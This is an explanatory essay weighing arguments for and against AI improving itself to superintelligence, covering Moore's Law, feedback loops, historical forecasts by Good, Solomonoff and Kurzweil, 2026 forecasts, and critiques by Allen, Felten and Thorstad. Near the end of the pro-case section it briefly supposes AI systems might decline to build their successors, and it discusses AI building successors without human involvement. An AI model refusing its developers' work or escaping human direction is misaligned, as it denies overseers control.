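# Moore's Law, self-improving AI and the path to superintelligence: the case for and against

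## Moore's Law, today's AI and what self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build an even better one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines. Some researchers now expect AI to reach superintelligence this way, becoming far better than the best people in practically every intellectual field. Moore's Law, which also dates from 1965, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Historically, the cost per transistor has fallen as well.

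Supporters often combine Moore's Law with self-improvement, arguing that computing keeps getting cheaper, cheaper computing makes AI better, and better AI takes over more of the work of improving AI. Sceptics answer that Moore's Law is fading, that research gets harder as it advances, or that today's methods lack something more computing can't provide.

### What Moore observed

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors and their wiring. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, wanted to know how many components, such as transistors, a chip should hold to minimize the cost of each. A simple chip costs about the same to make and package however many components it holds, so adding more lowers the cost per component. Past some point, though, larger circuits are defective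 more often, and the cost per component rises again.

In 1965, chips with about 50 components had the lowest cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noted that this number had roughly doubled every year and expected it to keep doubling for at least ten more years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970. The evidence was thin. Moore drew the line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

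Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the trend down into its causes. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices, which left less of the surface unused. Moore expected no more than another factor of four from this last source. So Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Intel's *Press Kit* gives this version today, with the added condition of "minimal rise in cost". *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026), which uses processor data through 2025, reports that progress is now falling behind this pace too.

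People use "Moore's Law" loosely for four trends that moved together for decades. Two of them are transistor density, which is the number of transistors on a given area of silicon, and cost per transistor. Cost per transistor usually falls as density rises, but it can stall if each new generation of factories makes silicon more expensive to process.

Energy per operation followed a separate rule, Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor *k*, its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by *k*. The energy it uses per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by *k*³. The smaller transistor can also switch *k* times as fast, so its power falls by *k*², as does its area. A chip full of smaller, faster transistors therefore ran no hotter per square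 millimetre. Moore had already pointed out in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area. The rule broke down in the mid-2000s, when designers could no longer lower the voltage without letting too much current leak through transistors that were switched off. Density kept rising, but clock speeds mostly stopped increasing, and chip makers turned to running many processors side by side.

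The trend that matters most to an AI company is price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. It depends on the other three trends, but also on advances that have little to do with transistor size, such as chips designed for one kind of arithmetic or calculations that use shorter numbers. Price-performance can therefore keep improving for a while after density stalls. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), puts its growth at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, or a doubling roughly every 21 months.

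### How a current model is made and run

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Almost all leading models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens. It predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct one more likely. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers then run the model as an agent, in a loop where it can use tools, read the results and continue. The following sections use "the current framework" to mean large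 networks trained in these two stages and run as agents.

AI companies use computing in three ways. The first is to train the models they release. Pretraining takes about six operations per weight for every token, so a model with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. For their cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a chip that peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaches 15 to 35 percent of that peak in pretraining, and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 25 percent of peak and $2 an hour, pretraining the example model would take 10,000 chips about four weeks and cost about $13 million.

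Companies use experimental compute to find out what to train. Before a final run, they test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. By Denain and Wu's estimates, final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a higher share of the computation itself, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, most of the money goes to exploration, so how far AI can speed up AI research depends partly on whether it can reduce the need for experiments as well as for people.

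Inference compute runs the finished model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Inference was once used mainly to serve customers. Research now uses it too, because AI agents write code and run experiments, and because much of reinforcement learning involves a model generating attempts at tasks.

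Better methods can reduce the need for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given level of ability requires. If one training method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and a newer one needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is an old and modest target, and efficiency at the frontier may have grown at a different rate.

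Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three factors. Only one comes from better hardware, a 1.5-fold yearly rise in price-performance. Spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10.

### Three loops, and where Moore's Law comes in

Each of those factors can become part of a feedback loop if AI starts to push it upward.

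In the software loop, AI improves the methods of AI while the stock of chips stays fixed. A better training method produces either a more capable model from the same hardware or a more efficient one, so that the same chips can run more copies. Those copies then work on improving the methods further. This loop does not depend on Moore's Law, so in principle it could continue even if chips never improved again.

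In the chip loop, AI helps design and make better chips, which run better AI. This loop depends only partly on Moore's Law. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists new manufacturing tools and processes separately from better chip designs for existing processes. New processes can extend Moore's Law, while better designs get more computation out of transistors of the same size. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, add that AI and robots could build more factories and so produce more chips. This would require a great deal of physical work but no improvement in the chips.

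In the investment loop, AI earns revenue or attracts investors, the money buys more chips, and the chips train better AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, much of the industry's money comes from investors who expect future profits. Spending can therefore exceed what AI earns, but the loop can also stop if investors change their minds. Moore's Law lets each dollar buy more computing. Without it, the loop still works, but every increase in computing requires a matching increase in spending.

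"Moore's Law-driven self-improvement" therefore combines the claim that better chips will keep making computation cheaper with the claim that AI can use computation to speed up AI progress. Moore's Law could end while the software and investment loops continued. Chips could also keep improving for decades while AI proved poor at research, in which case progress would continue at whatever pace people and hardware allowed.

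A toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, and that Ord retells, combines the two claims into one mechanism. In the model, AIs do all the work that keeps Moore's Law going. When computing speed doubles, they think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord notes that the model leaves out the increasing labour and capital that each doubling has needed, the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips, and the limit that physics eventually sets.

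### Four meanings of recursive self-improvement

In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event whose task was to say when recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. The group soon found that it had to define the term. It might apply when people still do some of the steps and AI speeds up the rest, which Conitzer thinks already happens (*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, 2026). It might also apply only when AI does everything except supply its own hardware, or when people do nothing but approve its proposals. Writers use the term in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

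In the weakest sense, self-improvement is any feedback in which a technology contributes to its own improvement. Such feedback is common, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips powering better chip design tools. Ord deliberately uses the term this broadly, to include cases where people do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off.

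A second sense is full automation of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". A company that can automate this work may not have done so. Cunningham and colleagues observe that it might keep human researchers because of regulation or slow adoption, even after AI could match them at the same cost.

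Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. For this to happen, each improvement has to help the search for the next one by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find. Later sections give the formula. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of work on self-improving AI, cautions that gains over a limited number of generations need not lead to sustained acceleration.

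The strongest sense of self-improvement is an intelligence explosion, a very fast, self-driven rise from about human level to far beyond it. Some economists define an explosion more strictly. For Cunningham and colleagues, AI capabilities must go to infinity in finite time, as computing speed does in Solomonoff's model. Ord distinguishes this from growth that is faster than exponential but finite at every date, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A model that predicts infinity must stop describing reality before that point. A rise that levelled off at a very high ceiling could still transform the world, so the looser definition is more useful for most purposes.

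Fully automating AI research would not by itself lead to an intelligence explosion, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a company has handed all its AI research to AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, and the first doubling takes a year. To keep the arithmetic simple, the workforce grows only when a doubling is complete. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how much more work each doubling takes than the one before.

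| Work per doubling, relative to the previous one | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | Slows down |
| 2 times | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 times | 1 year | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months | Speeds up, without limit within four years |

AI does all the research in every row, but progress still slows in the first because the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows. The example leaves out limits on experimental compute, which could slow progress even in the third row, and improvements in the quality of the AI researchers, which could prevent the slowdown in the first.

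Acceleration can also happen without automating research. Davidson and colleagues cite the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but about 60 years to double from 1.6 billion. More people grew more food and found better ways of growing it. That acceleration has since ended. Davidson and colleagues expect any such acceleration to end once returns diminish steeply enough.

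AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do about everything a skilled person can do intellectually. Superintelligence, as defined above, lies well beyond that. Authors define both terms differently, which explains some of the disagreement over dates. Genewein and colleagues use a less demanding definition of AGI, roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They note that the first such system will already be superhuman at many of these tasks, since current models are. Their definition of superintelligence is more demanding, requiring a system to reliably outperform, in virtually all fields, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A system such as AlphaFold does not qualify, because it is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but does little else.

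## The case that today's AI can build its way to superintelligence

There are two versions of the argument that AI could improve itself until it reaches superintelligence. The older one relies on ever faster chips, and the newer one mostly on better software. Both start from Good's 1965 paper.

### Good's argument and what it assumes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) concluded that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion." He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

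By definition, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The explosion also depends on how large each further improvement would be and how long it would take, and the definition specifies neither. Nor does it specify how people would build the first such machine. Good thought they would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled these gaps with explicit premises. In *The Singularity* (2010), he argued that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then superintelligence, which he defined as being as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He was cautious about timing, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

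Chalmers supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers expects them to find an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve. A learning algorithm is a good example, because its designers can refine it and train it for longer. Copying a human brain in software is harder to extend, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent.

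The third premise introduces Good's explosion. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent gain instead led to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but suspects that gains would grow from one generation to the next. Even a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. One example from the top of one field is weak support for a rule about many generations of machines, though the rule only has to hold until AI reaches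 superintelligence.

### Faster chips, faster researchers

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which AI gets faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about AI's dangers, summarized the speed argument in 1996: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Subjective years are years as the researchers experience them, and researchers who run on the computers they improve experience more of them per calendar year with each doubling.

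The result is the series from Solomonoff's toy model. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so the twentieth takes about two minutes. After *n* doublings, the researchers run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. This total approaches four years but never exceeds it. After ten doublings, the researchers run 1,024 times as fast, with about a day and a half of the four years left.

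Chalmers points out that if each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the four years. That is physically impossible, but he thinks both could still go far beyond human levels before reaching physical limits.

The halving series assumes that each doubling takes only thought, with no waiting for experiments, factories or deliveries, so a new generation of chips can arrive in two minutes. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018 in sealed boxes and asked how much Moore's Law would speed up. The engineers would have faster tools but would not think any faster. For the series to hold, thinking would have to speed up, along with everything else that limits the work.

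It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, so that harder problems never use up the gain in speed.

Finally, the series equates speed with insight. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) calculated from Moore's Law that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But Hall also noted that chimpanzees will never create an AI as intelligent as a chimpanzee, however long they work on it. A sped-up AI of average human intelligence might likewise get a lot of work done without finding the ideas that would improve it.

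Solomonoff, whose name often goes with the four-year series, also used a more careful model. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, artificial researchers cost money and join a human community that is already improving computers. Solomonoff wrote *c* for the size of the whole research community, *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for yearly spending on artificial researchers. Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and two equations connect them:

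*dc/dt* = *R x*

*d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *A c*

In the first equation, money buys new researchers at the current price of computing. In the second, a larger community makes that price fall faster. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years.

With any positive spending, the research community becomes infinite at a finite date. This takes less than five years if a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has (*R* = 1). It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that budget and more than 21 with a hundredth, so cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

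Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. At the assumed rate of progress, 10,000 such machines would cost $100 million by 2025, and if spending continued at $10 million a year from then on, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later. He took this as a sign that the equations break down, and instead forecast a research community at least 100 times as large.

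Solomonoff thought the weak point of his model was its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, had arrived in time. The model also starts only once human-level AI exists. Solomonoff thought the main bottleneck to reaching that level was the lack of a general theory of problem solving, which might take anywhere from one to 50 years to find.

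### Extrapolating the hardware

Other early optimists used hardware trends to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected computers this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

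Moravec answered those who expected chip progress to end by pointing to the mid-1970s, when experienced engineers warned that components about three micrometres wide were close to the limit. Research laboratories already had solutions to the engineers' problems, and the industry paid to develop them once it needed them.

The hardware estimate looks reasonable today, since the peak speed of a single rented AI chip exceeds Moravec's figure, although only on a narrow kind of arithmetic. But people could have enough computing power for a brain and still not know how to program one.

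The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next and attracts more money to the work, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He therefore expected Moore's Law to end by 2019, another technology to take over, and computing power to keep growing without end.

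This argument is the strongest reply to the objection that Moore's Law must end, because it does not depend on transistors. But it relies on the inference that a sixth technology will arrive because the previous five did. The predicted acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the long-run record of price-performance, which has doubled less often than once a year.

Some supporters of the intelligence explosion argument had already given up on hardware forecasts by 2010. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, but he later marked it obsolete and stopped endorsing the hardware argument. Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

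### The modern argument in five premises

Chalmers also observed that the process could in principle start below human level. It needs only an ability that helps to create systems with more of that same ability, and one of Chalmers's examples was programming. Today's optimists have in effect adopted this version. AI does not have to surpass people at everything before it starts to improve itself, as Good's machine did. It only has to be useful enough to speed up work on its successor. The strongest form of the case has five premises:

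1. Most progress in AI comes from large amounts of ordinary engineering and experiment, and little of it from rare insights.
2. AI can already do much of this work, and its share is growing.
3. The work that remains for people, such as choosing which problems to pursue, will either leave progress fast or pass to AI as well.
4. Each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one by more than enough to offset the next one being harder to find.
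5. Neither a shortage of chips, nor a limit to what current methods can learn, nor a decision to stop will end the process before superintelligence.

If all five hold, AI built with today's methods can build its way to superintelligence.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic defend the first premise with the recent history of the field. They argue that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. The policy writer Dean Ball similarly writes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that gains come from small changes to the network, better training data and better tools, and that much of the work amounts to writing software. This is a fair account of how companies improve an existing method, but it is weaker evidence about how they will get past its limits, since the transformer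 itself was one of the rare insights.

To support the second premise, optimists point to the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete and to the share of code they write, which was more than 80 percent at Anthropic by May 2026. Ball also cites the companies' stated plans. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated research workforce in about two years. Ball still saw large gaps, because models were unreliable at experiments lasting several days and often could not come up with any interesting hypotheses.

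Ball's answer to that weakness also supports the third premise. A researcher with a good idea could have many automated junior researchers test many versions of it. Favaro and Clark argue that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, each person can direct far more work than before. They also suspect that AI lacks "research taste" only for now and will acquire it, just as it learned to explain jokes.

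Favaro and Clark describe even their conservative case, in which people keep choosing the direction, as "compounding acceleration". But Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that they cite, suggests that a fixed human share of the work allows only one large speed-up. Suppose choosing the direction takes 5 percent of the time behind each advance, and AI reduces the other 95 percent to nothing. Progress becomes 20 times as fast, but can't get any faster however good AI becomes at its own part. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking, so even the conservative case depends on AI acquiring research taste. They admit it is unclear whether today's training methods can give AI that judgement.

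The fourth premise is Chalmers's proportionality thesis applied to AI research, and optimists disagree about how strongly to state it. Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a leading company's algorithmic efficiency rises about fourfold a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would make that 40-fold. Ball finds this unlikely, because human researchers may already find most of the gains worth having. He suggests that automation might raise the yearly gain to eightfold, or only to 4.8-fold. The research group Forethought is more confident. Its paper *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* estimates that AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In the paper's model, this is enough for progress to accelerate without more chips, though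 the paper treats the fixed stock of chips as one of two major obstacles.

In support of the fifth premise, Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Hall's best argument is that there is no apparent limit to what the scientific community can learn, even though individual scientists forget, age and die. Anyone who can build one human-level machine can build a community of them. These arguments make a ceiling at human level unlikely, but they apply to machines in general and leave open whether large networks trained in today's way can get that far.

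Favaro and Clark consider a future in which progress stalls, either because good judgement requires a replacement for the transformer or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely because every ability they can measure has so far kept improving along the same curve. They think it more likely that AI takes over much of the work while people keep setting the direction. In their third scenario, AI builds its own successors, and progress depends entirely on how much computing power is available and how quickly AI finds ways to use it better.

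### Two forecasts from 2026

In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the probability of that third scenario, giving at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. Clark's estimate for 2027 was 30 percent. Clark described this view as reluctant because its implications are so large. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark added that the trend would, if anything, speed up.

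Clark based the forecast largely on public benchmarks. One of them, SWE-bench, tests whether models can fix real bugs in existing software, and the best score rose from 2 percent in 2023 to 93.9 percent. Bug fixes are easier to check than decisions about which research to do, so Clark assumed that progress in fixing bugs would carry over to choosing research. The forecast is also for full automation, which would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion.

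In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), which estimated how much faster AI must be making the researchers themselves. Cotra worked backwards from a report on AI research at Anthropic by METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models. The report estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the redacted report.

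AI progress comes from better methods and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. For example, if methods had supplied half of earlier progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

Better methods require both labour and experimental compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with compute unchanged, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which a company probably could not match no matter how many people it hired.

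If better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who improve it, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive and the tenfold estimate very uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If methods had supplied half of earlier progress, applying Cotra's steps to that range gives 2.6 to 25 times as much labour, before the correction for harder ideas.

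The extrapolation also depends on the fourth premise. By Cotra's own reasoning, AI has to provide more and more help just to sustain the new pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find. A year of doubled progress could therefore lead to an explosion, or progress could stay at the faster pace without accelerating further.

### Which premises critics deny

Some critics reject the fourth premise because they think research gets harder faster than AI gets better. The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, pointed out that chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen made a related objection to Kurzweil. Others reject the premise because research needs experiments as well as thought. They argue that millions of AI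 researchers would end up waiting for the same chips to run their experiments.

Critics who think AGI needs a new framework can accept that AI does most of the engineering. They deny that enough engineering will produce the missing insight, that AI will acquire research taste through more of the same training, or that current methods can reach superintelligence at all. Those who doubt the reported speed-ups dispute the second premise, or at least the size of the speed-up. Even Favaro and Clark think productivity has grown less than lines of code per engineer.

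The end of Moore's Law would undermine the halving series and Solomonoff's model, which both require computing to keep getting faster or cheaper, but it would not undermine the five premises.

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was a lack of will. People might refuse to build the AI systems it requires, or those systems might decline to build their successors. Favaro and Clark expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

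## The case that progress gets harder faster than AI gets better

Many critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis accept that AI can help improve AI, but they doubt that this help will grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

### Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT's *Technology Review*. They were replying to Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to far exceed human intelligence by about 2045. Allen and Greaves thought this might happen one day, but not that soon.

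Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns describes past progress, and that such laws "will work until they don't". *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which reprints much of the exchange, also includes their argument that faster computers only run existing programs faster, while human-level AI would need much better programs. They believed that nobody could write those programs without first understanding human cognition, which scientists had barely begun to do.

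They expected that understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more", according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Even a perfect map of the brain would not be enough to understand it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with a bird. Nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy without knowing how the parts work together.

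Allen and Greaves also considered building the equivalent of a brain from scratch, and expected the same brake to slow that work. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* objects that they gave too little evidence about rates of progress. Even slow progress might be enough to reach the goal by 2045.

Kurzweil replied about a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book he was criticizing. He argued that the price-performance of computing is predictable even though individual projects are not, just as a gas behaves predictably as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He also pointed out that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they had a stronger reason to look for a replacement.

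Kurzweil argued that the genome contains the brain's design in only tens of millions of bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must come from repeated patterns. Researchers could work out how the repeated parts function and use the same methods in AI.

The genome limits how long a description of the brain's basic design has to be, but that description could still be hard to find or understand. The gas comparison is weaker still, because physicists can explain why the average behaviour of molecules is stable, while Kurzweil mainly had a record of past progress.

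Developers built today's AI models by training large networks on data, without a detailed theory of human cognition, so the slow progress of brain science did not hold them back as Allen expected. This undermines part of Allen's argument, but the complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself if each improvement to an already complicated system makes the next one harder.

### The argument from chess

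Ed Felten tried to estimate how strong such a brake might be, starting from the straight-line rise in chess programs' ratings. In his post for Princeton CITP, he asked what would happen if designing AI were like chess, so that exponentially more intelligence brought only steady gains in the ability to design machines. He assumed that intelligence, *I*, improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

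*dI/dt* = *k* log *I*

Logarithms grow very slowly. An AI with an intelligence of 1,000,000 on some scale would make progress only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 1,000. Since the rate, *k* log *I*, hardly changes, the time needed to reach a level *I* is roughly *I* divided by *k* log *I*. After a long time *T*, intelligence has therefore grown in proportion to *T* log *T*. Between *T* = 1,000 and *T* = 1,000,000, it rises about 2,000-fold, compared with 1,000-fold if growth were linear.

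Other assumptions give very different results. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 10 and at first improves by one unit a year.

| Rate of improvement | Course of intelligence | Time to go from 10 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to intelligence squared | Infinite after 10 years | Just under 10 years |
| Proportional to intelligence | Exponential | 69 years |
| Proportional to the logarithm of intelligence | Barely faster than a straight line | About 2,900 years |
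| Constant | Straight line | 9,990 years |

Chess is weak evidence for choosing the logarithm. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 percent. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. The same progress therefore looks linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds, and nobody knows which measure better matches the ability to design AI.

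Chess programs were also designed by people rather than by earlier programs, so their record doesn't show how much faster the work would have gone with more intelligent designers. If better AI shortens the time between generations, small gains can add up quickly. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in finite time even if every generation adds the same fixed amount, provided the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Felten's equation rules this out by assumption, because it fixes how much intelligence improves per unit of time.

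Felten acknowledged that "we can't know for sure" whether designing machines is like chess. He found the comparison very plausible based on his knowledge of complexity theory, which studies how much more computers can achieve with more resources. His example refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since a machine could improve itself forever without one, but it doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely.

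### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but questions whether its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude greater than ours.

Thorstad regards sustained rapid growth in AI's ability as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. In 1960, a well-known model of world population predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad says the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Predicting a sudden explosion in AI's ability requires the most evidence. Predicting that it will double every two years for 20 years requires less, although that would still be a thousandfold increase.

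Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. He argues that using AI systems as researchers wouldn't remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people working on them.

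The best reply is that a better AI, unlike a new drug, can do research in its own field. Thorstad notes that some models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity, so the disagreement is about whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough to make up for it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reviews estimates of the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, the level above which progress would accelerate without extra resources. The data are poor, partly because counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields.

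Thorstad also expects bottlenecks of the kind that Amdahl's law describes. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power plants, which take a long time to build. He adds that people have worked on algorithms for a long time, so the best ones may already be close to the limit. The software loop doesn't need new factories, but it can still run short of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report efficiency gains since 2019, which suggest that neural networks were not close to a limit in 2019.

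Data could be another bottleneck. Today's models need huge numbers of examples, and collecting them for every job could take years or decades. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that AI would first find algorithms that learn from much less data and then use them to learn the jobs. He expects a shortage of data to slow an explosion but not stop it. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news outlet Transformer, the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed objects that AI research itself requires skills that take real-world experience to learn. Davidson's plan works only if AI can master those skills with today's data-intensive methods.

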